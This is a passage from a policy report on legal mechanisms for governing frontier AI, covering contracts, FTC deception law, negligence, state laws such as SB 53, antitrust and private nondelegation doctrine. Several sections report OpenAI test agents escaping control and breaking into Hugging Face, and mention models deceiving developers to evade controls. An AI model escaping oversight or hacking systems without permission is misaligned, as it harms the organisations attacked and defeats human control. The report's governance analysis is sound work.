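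A court order would be more useful in an emergency. If members had agreed to switch off a model whenever SAFA's duty officer asked, and one refused, SAFA could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within a day or so if SAFA shows that it will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Voluntary rules can't gain legal force much faster than this, but no published plan for SAFA includes such a clause. The public normally could not enforce the clause, because outsiders can sue on a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right.

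SAFA could also expel the member without going to court. The member could then ask a judge to check whether SAFA had followed its own rules. California courts also require a fair procedure when membership has real economic importance. Expulsion would do little harm if SAFA were only a discussion group, but it could cost a company a lot of business if cloud providers and large customers insisted on a SAFA certificate. A rule that powerful would also attract antitrust suits. A member that expects to be expelled can resign first, unless the agreement holds it to a notice period.

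### Conditions on government purchases

A federal agency could enforce the 24-hour rule by writing it into its contract with the developer. The agency would have to show that the developer broke the contract. It could then withhold payment, end the contract or, for serious misconduct, temporarily bar the developer from federal work.

Lying about compliance is riskier than failing to comply. Under the False Claims Act, the Justice Department or a whistleblower acting on the government's behalf can sue a contractor that knowingly made a false claim about something material to payment. A contractor found liable owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's allegation that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts.

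Both *Governing AI Without Agencies* and Thomas recommend purchasing conditions because the president could start using them immediately. These conditions don't bind companies that want no government contracts, and they apply only to what a contract covers, which may exclude experimental models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on test versions of OpenAI's models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

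### Promises to the public

A company that publicly promises to follow SAFA's rules can face a claim for deception if it breaks them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For a first offence the usual remedy is an order to stop, which often lasts 20 years, and each breach of the order can bring a fine of more than $50,000. State attorneys general can enforce similar laws, and many can seek fines for a first offence. The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

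The FTC has used this power to police self-regulation before. TRUSTe sold seals certifying that websites protected their visitors' privacy. In 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC charged that it had skipped a promised annual check more than 1,000 times. An AI auditor that handed out certificates without doing the work could face the same charge.

Whether a broken promise counts as deception depends largely on how the company worded it. "We report every escape within 24 hours" is a factual claim that records can disprove. The White House accord mostly describes what companies should do, so a company that falls short of it hasn't necessarily misled anyone. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, because the judges considered the code aspirational. Strict use of deception law may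 therefore lead companies to make vaguer promises.

### Industry custom in negligence cases

People injured by an AI incident can sue the developer for negligence, whether or not it belongs to SAFA. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their injury. The usual remedy is compensation. A published SAFA standard would help them prove a lack of reasonable care, even against a developer that never agreed to the standard, because lawyers could show it to a jury as evidence of what careful developers do.

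Following industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that the crews would have avoided if they had heard the weather forecast on working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A weak SAFA rule would therefore give SAFA's members little protection.

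SAFA itself might be liable. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against an association of blood banks, which had not called for a test that might have kept HIV-infected blood from a patient. Other courts have often refused to hold standards bodies responsible for accidents, so the risk varies from state to state.

Negligence law gives companies a reason to be careful before an incident, but that reason is weaker for the worst incidents because victims can recover only what the developer can pay. Courts also tend to deny compensation for purely financial losses, which are the main harm in many hacks.

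### Regulation and insurance

An agency can turn a private standard into law by incorporating it into a regulation. If the agency proves a violation of the regulation, it can impose the penalties its own statute allows. A 1995 federal law tells agencies to use private consensus standards where practical. OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, adopted many of its first rules this way in the early 1970s. Europe's harmonised standards also give private texts legal effect, but by a different method.

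This route is difficult for frontier AI for two reasons. An agency normally adopts one dated edition of a standard and must amend the regulation before a later edition becomes binding, but Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter. More fundamentally, no federal agency has general authority over frontier models, so CAISI could endorse SAFA's tests but could not fine a developer for failing them.

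A legislature can instead reward companies for following a private standard. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses that followed a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against some lawsuits after a data breach. A similar law for AI would give developers a reason to join SAFA without requiring them to, but if the standard turned out to be weak, victims could lose lawsuits they would otherwise have won.

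Insurers can enforce standards without any new law. They could cover only developers with a SAFA certificate, charge others more, or refuse a claim from a developer that had broken a condition of its policy. If a developer lied about something material in its application, the insurer could ask a court to cancel the policy from the start. Travelers did this in 2022, alleging that an electronics manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

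Developers do not have to insure their frontier models, however, and the largest can pay ordinary claims themselves. Losses from an extreme event would be too large and unpredictable for insurers to price with confidence. Insurers would probably exclude such events or cap payouts, and would then have less reason to check whether a developer was working to prevent them.

### State laws that build on a company's own framework

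Laws in California, New York and Illinois go further than any of these routes. They start from the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer takes account of national, international and industry-consensus standards, which gives a body like SAFA a way to get its rules into these frameworks. If a developer writes SAFA's 24-hour rule into its framework, breaking the rule becomes a violation of state law.

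Only the state attorney general can sue over that violation. The attorney general must prove that the company did not follow its own framework, but does not have to prove harm to anyone. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of any covered company's revenue. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

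SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not clearly qualify, so SAFA's rule would add to existing requirements even in California.

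New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers above the same revenue threshold as California's law and also requires them to publish a framework. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no state had required before, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This makes Gadinis's point more urgent, because an audit is only as demanding as the document the auditors work from. SAFA's planned standards could fill the gap, but SAFA would then help decide how strictly its own founders are audited under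 state law.

These three laws give a voluntary body's rules their best chance of legal force, but Congress could take that chance away. Members of Congress have already tried to override state AI laws, as Duball notes. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, SAFA's rules would again depend on contracts and the other weaker means of enforcement.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Two California lawsuits are now testing how far older laws reach. In the earlier one, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Duball describes the suit as a class action, but other reports describe a claim by a single organization. LASST seeks no damages, but asks for an order barring OpenAI from accessing computer systems without authorisation, including through its agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI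 lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). CNBC reported that the suit appeared to be the first public case to try to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes such access. It brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which a private party can challenge an unlawful business practice only if it has lost money or property. The agents did not hack LASST, but LASST argues that it meets this requirement because its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach, Bot Mutiny reports. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent at least 200 hours countering an insurer's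 policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

It may be harder to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, since the company maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. LASST alleges that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and it points to OpenAI's decision to disable cyber safeguards during the tests. Another California law, AB 316, prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST still has to prove everything else. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

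The state does not have to show a loss of its own. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in the same court on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53. Part of the case is about an alleged broken promise. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

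Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted each of those as one violation, the fines would come to little more than $200,000. Counting each user OpenAI misled as a violation would make them far larger. OpenAI objects that California has singled it out although other major AI firms face similar challenges (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*).

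The Florida Attorney General, who had already sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law, requested a temporary injunction on 28 September barring the company from developing models without independent oversight. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would need an outside overseer before SAFA opened.

By mid-November no outlet had reported a ruling in either California case. The state filed its complaint about four months after the breach. Bonta had needed a subpoena before then, and the state says it produced mostly public information and redacted documents. Lawsuits this slow cannot stop an emergency already under way, though they can change how companies prepare for the next one.

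### Antitrust limits on cooperation

*Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the central legal limit on private governance. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the FTC and the states can also act. A business harmed by such an agreement can recover three times its losses.

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for three months, they would be competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell. They would argue that the delay protected the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. A court can consider whether a restraint helps or harms competition,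 but only Congress can make an exception on the ground that competition itself is too dangerous.

A rule that every model must pass a published safety test is easier to defend than the coordinated slowdown, because each company can release its model as soon as it passes, and buyers may be more willing to use a product they can trust. Hassabis's tests therefore need legal protection less.

Excluding an outsider creates a separate risk. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas-industry association refused its seal of approval to a new burner, and utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to sue. If cloud providers agreed to host only models with a SAFA certificate, and SAFA refused one to Cohere, Cohere could bring a similar case. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court held the exchange liable for making its members cut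 their private wires to two outside dealers without giving the dealers an explanation or a hearing.

Expelling a member is not automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supply store. The Court held that the store would need to show more than the expulsion itself, for example that the cooperative had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete. A young SAFA might have neither, but this defence would weaken as its certificate became more valuable.

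The Court has also punished abuse of the standard-writing process. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used the society's letterhead to suggest that a rival's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. The Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. Gomez accuses SAFA's founders of forming a "cartel," which is the kind of conduct these cases address, but has so far produced no evidence.

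The founders do not have an antitrust defence just because the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their price-fixing scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court ruled that officials cannot grant immunity that Congress has not authorised.

A 2004 statute gives standards bodies limited protection under antitrust law. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standard-setting against its harm to competition, and a body that notifies the government in advance pays only actual damages, not triple. To qualify, a body must have an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, so one consisting only of three founders might not. The statute does not protect the companies taking part. SAFA's founders could ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular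 plan, but a favourable answer would not stop a state or a rival from suing. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent questions about pandemic projects within seven days.

Antitrust law interferes much less with other emergency work. A company may switch off its own model at any time, and others may independently do the same. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. SAFA could therefore pass on a warning about a dangerous flaw with little antitrust risk, as long as members did not discuss prices or launch plans.

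### The Defense Production Act exemption

The voluntary agreement that Thomas proposes would rest on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The president would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general would also have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The government would then publish the agreement, which would expire after five years unless officials renewed it.

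Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. They must prove that they acted within its terms, and they lose the defence if their aim was to break antitrust law. They also have a defence against customers' breach-of-contract claims, which would be valuable in an AI emergency. It applies if the breach was mainly caused by something the company did during an emergency to carry out the agreement. For example, a developer that switched off a model for this reason could use the defence if the hospitals and banks paying for the model sued.

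The exemption takes time to arrange. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment, but the agreement didn't take effect until August 2020, after the president had delegated the power in March. AI companies would need an agreement in place before an emergency began. Government officials would also have to approve its terms and supervise the meetings, so SAFA would lose some of the independence its founders want. The agreement would protect only the companies that chose to cooperate, and a developer that refused to switch off its model would not violate section 708.

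## The case for a government regulator with its own powers

Supporters of a government regulator want the law to require any frontier developer to stop running a model when an official orders it, even if the developer never joined an industry body. They would trust only a public authority with the power to give that order, because it answers to voters and does not need the companies' consent.

### Why the power should be public

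An agency's authority comes from a statute and covers every company the statute describes. Meta could not opt out of a law on frontier models the way it could stay out of SAFA. Congress can also let an agency inspect offices, demand records, order a company to stop an activity and ask a court to punish a company that refuses. But a foreign developer with no staff, servers or customers in the United States could ignore such an order, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

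Dario Amodei, whose company is helping to plan SAFA, wrote that a single company that breaks ranks can endanger everyone, however careful the others are, which is the main reason for covering every company. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) covers the essay. Amodei added that no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies "as a complete solution", which leaves room for SAFA as a partial one. Stan reports that in September Bill Gates also called self-regulation insufficient.

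In *Fear Itself*, a commentary for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Wilkins (2026) is more suspicious of the companies' motives. They can use safety as a "moat" against competitors, and talk of extinction can distract the public from more immediate harms. Wilkins wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. A private board could invite them too, but they would have little recourse if it ignored them. A government agency normally has to publish its proposed rules, respond to significant comments and defend the result in court, and Congress can question its head in public.

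Eighty percent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, according to an article in Lawfare. The article favours a supervised industry body, but the figure is compatible with either that or a government regulator with its own powers.

### Certification on the model of aviation

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, its manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets published safety standards. If the manufacturer fails to do so, airlines can't fly the aircraft, even if the FAA hasn't proved that it is dangerous.

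Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed similar treatment for frontier AI. Every model above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents involving any of the four risks.

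A government agency could do the testing itself, or it could authorize private organizations to do it and inspect them. Amodei's proposal therefore has more in common with Thomas's supervised body than the comparison with the FAA suggests. In both, private experts may examine the model, while a public official can take it off the market.

Amodei had previously supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53, reasoning that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have required the wrong tests. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Under a rigid list of requirements, Amodei writes, a company is likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Amodei decided binding rules were needed after Claude Mythos Preview, an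 Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, showed that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

The lesson about rigid lists still applies to the new proposal, because a company can revise its own policy much more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Aviation standards also draw on decades of accident investigations, while methods for testing frontier models are still unsettled.

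The FAA is not fully independent of the companies it regulates either. It authorises some employees of manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which regulators grounded in 2019 after two crashes. An AI agency would face even more pressure to delegate, because a handful of companies hold so much of the relevant knowledge.

### The November outline

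On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for federal legislation. Stanton describes them as follows:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
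3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The June proposal concentrated on deployment, whereas this one would also let the government stop training and internal use. This matters for extreme events because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents were running on test versions when they broke into Hugging Face, so a check before commercial release would have come too late.

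Evaluators embedded in AI companies could spot a problem without waiting for the developer to report it. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators voluntarily, but under a statute, a company could not remove them when they found something embarrassing.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. It also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies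 are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026).

These figures help explain why Amodei wants a statute. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, but if its American rivals had to wait too, it could stay ahead of them. Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but Anthropic chose the length of that delay itself, and no competitor had to match it.

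The fifth element, pacing, is the least developed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A regulator would need to measure that level reliably before it could enforce a limit, so the testing problem applies here too. Amodei would also tighten controls on China's access to chips and data centres, so that slower development in the United States would not allow Chinese companies to catch up.

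Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits by people it had harmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, a regulator that held companies only to Anthropic's standard would still allow too much risk.

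### Lessons from financial crises

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, also written for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) would give industry bodies a narrow role. Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary for financial institutions, accepts that they could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing", and argues that public oversight would have to lead. Otherwise, Steele worries, policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

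Finance offers some strong evidence for this view. In 2004 the SEC began supervising the largest US investment banks under a voluntary programme, because Congress had not given it the power to require them to take part. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had sold itself to JPMorgan, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale to Bank of America. Christopher Cox, then SEC chairman, closed the programme and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". A government agency ran this programme, so the case is a better warning about the voluntary federal reviews in Trump's June order than about SAFA.

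The scandal over Libor, an interest-rate benchmark used in contracts around the world, is a closer parallel to SAFA. The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, ran the benchmark using banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. Some banks submitted false figures to help their traders or to look healthier than they were. After the scandal broke in 2012, Britain brought the benchmark under statutory regulation, and the association gave up running it. A SAFA that relied on developers' own incident reports would have a similar weakness unless auditors could check the underlying records.

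But agencies with statutory powers failed in the same crisis. The Office of Thrift Supervision regulated Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, and oversaw the parent company of the insurer AIG. Its budget came from fees on the institutions it supervised, some of which could switch to another regulator. Congress abolished it in 2010. This history supports Steele's doubts about self-regulation, but it also suggests that a new AI agency should not have to compete for the companies it regulates or lose money when one of them leaves.

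### The blocked bills in the Senate

A regulator with these powers would need an act of Congress. Senators promoted several AI safety bills in September 2026, but the Senate passed none of them. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make safety reviews mandatory. Warner sought unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

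Cruz's objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone. He was himself negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. People familiar with the matter considered it the only viable bill before 2027, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. A Senate draft from the same month would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of Cruz's objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

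John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had sought unanimous consent earlier in the month for the AI Emergency Button Act, which also failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on another AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senators in both parties evidently wanted some form of regulation but had not agreed on which.

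Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing the bill, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsor must introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised to make AI "a top priority". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, so supporters would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override it. But Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

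### Expertise, speed and judicial review

Governments can evidently build technical expertise in AI. Some of the evidence that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, gives for the risks of advanced AI comes from tests by Britain's AI safety institute, a government body. Frazier nevertheless argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting those risks or judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Unlike a testing institute, a regulator would also need lawyers, inspectors and enforcement staff.

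Amodei's outline reduces the problem by letting outside organizations run the tests. The agency would still need enough experts to notice a bad test and to question a developer's explanation. Otherwise it would depend on the knowledge of the companies it regulates.

Speed is a harder problem for an agency that has to write rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete. Amodei complains of similar delays in medicine, where drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process. An AI agency that took even a fraction of that time would be testing models that developers had already replaced.

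Congress can avoid part of the delay by putting the main duties in the statute. If the law barred anyone from releasing a frontier model without clearance, a slow regulator would hold up the release while the public stayed protected. The wait would burden the developer and people who could have used the model. An agency can also issue an order against one company without writing a general rule, and Congress can make such an order effective immediately, with a hearing afterwards. These measures don't help if a dangerous model is already in use and the agency doesn't know about it.

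Courts would then decide how much of the agency's work to uphold. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, still requires them to respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to an agency. Congress could therefore state that the agency decides, within limits set by the statute, which models count as frontier AI and what risk is unacceptable, since vague wording would lead to years of litigation.

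Judges also still give agencies a lot of leeway on technical facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told lower courts to be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. A finding that a model could help someone build a pathogen might qualify as such a prediction. The Court's 2024 ruling on jury trials concerned SEC fines, so it would be less of an obstacle to an emergency order to switch off a model.

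### Political misuse and the Anthropic case

A power to stop any model could also become a way to punish a developer the president dislikes, particularly since the president can now fire the head of almost any agency. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect government systems from untrustworthy suppliers.

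The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). As of mid-November, the September ruling stood.

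Opponents of a powerful agency can argue from this that an official who could block training might do far more damage than one who controls purchasing. A company that lost several months to an unlawful order might never regain its position, even if it later won in court. The appeals court's reasoning is also broad, because nearly every developer can influence its own models, and the government could make a similar argument against any of them.

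But the Pentagon did this without an AI regulator, and officials imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June without an AI licensing law. Keeping AI safety out of the government's hands would therefore leave the government with several blunt powers and no procedure designed for AI. A statute with published criteria could be fairer if Congress also restricted the older powers. Otherwise, an administration that lost under the new law could turn to procurement or export rules.

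Amodei still wants the government to have the power to block models, despite Anthropic's experience. The June proposal would limit that power to the four named risks and add protections against political favouritism. The November outline proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Amodei also wants any company facing adverse government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

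These safeguards would be hardest to apply in an emergency, when officials may have to shut down a model before a hearing and may rely on classified evidence. A judge with security clearance could review that evidence in private soon after the shutdown order. Congress could also make such orders expire after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless officials justified an extension to a court.

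## Whether the US Constitution allows a private body to bind AI companies

Congress could require every frontier developer to join an industry body, but the Constitution limits what that body could do to its members. The main limit is the private nondelegation doctrine, under which private parties may not exercise government power unless a government agency keeps adequate control over them. The doctrine does not restrict SAFA as its founders now plan it, because a voluntary agreement between companies involves no government power, but it matters for Thomas's supervised body, whose rules would bind companies that never agreed to them. Joseph Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, calls compulsory membership "the constitutional hinge" for this reason.

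### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

The doctrine comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases about coal regulation. A New Deal statute let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because private businesses were regulating their own competitors. Congress then changed the scheme so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices and other rules, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

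The doctrine rests on the separation of powers and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). The separation of powers stops Congress from giving away the government's authority, and due process protects a company from rivals who might write the rules to hurt it. An AI body would raise a stronger due process concern than FINRA does, because nearly all of its dozen or so members would compete directly with one another.

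In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the doctrine to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's expenses and the revenues of the companies that pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set the companies' contributions. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the nonprofit's work automatically. The Court answered that the FCC's approval counted even if it came easily, as long as none of the nonprofit's recommendations took effect without it.

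This helps supporters of an AI body, because a supervising agency could approve the body's technical work without repeating all of it. But the nonprofit made no policy, and the FCC appointed its board and approved its budget. Deciding how much help a model may give someone trying to build a bomb takes far more judgement than forecasting telephone revenue. The case also didn't settle whether a private body may investigate companies and punish them.

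### The disagreement over horse racing

Horse racing has produced the closest test so far. In 2020 Congress authorised a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC supervision. The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025) upheld the law as constitutional, while the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* (2026) held its enforcement provisions unconstitutional.

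The two courts agree that the Authority's rulemaking is constitutional now that the FTC can change its rules. At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the choice. The Fifth Circuit held in November 2022 that this limit on the FTC gave a private body the final say over the rules. Before the end of the year, Congress amended the law to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, using language from the statute that governs FINRA.

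The dispute is now about enforcement. The Authority can open investigations, demand records, search premises, impose fines and sue in federal court. Anyone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, and both can consider the case afresh. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

The Fifth Circuit thought review at the end of this process comes too late. By then private investigators may have searched a barn and questioned its owner, and if the owner settles, the FTC may never review the case. The judges imagined a city that let car enthusiasts with radar guns stop drivers and issue tickets, subject to later police review. They thought anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit. They also objected that the Authority could sue for an injunction without asking the FTC beforehand or afterwards.

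The Sixth Circuit upheld the law because it considered the two levels of review and the power to suspend penalties sufficient. It added that the FTC could by rule require the Authority to ask permission before enforcing anything. In September 2025, the Authority had itself proposed such a rule for subpoenas and lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had given these powers to the Authority and an agency could not rewrite the statute. Congress could avoid that argument in an AI law by writing the agency's control over enforcement into the statute.

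The two courts also applied the same test and reached opposite results. The challengers attacked the law as a whole, so they had to show that it had no valid applications. The Fifth Circuit thought they had, because the statute itself gave enforcement power to a private body. The Sixth Circuit could easily think of a valid application, such as penalizing a jockey caught on camera overusing the whip, which would require no search or subpoena. It left challenges to particular enforcement actions for later cases. An AI statute could therefore survive its first lawsuit and still lose a later one over the body's first use of its strongest power, possibly in the middle of an emergency.

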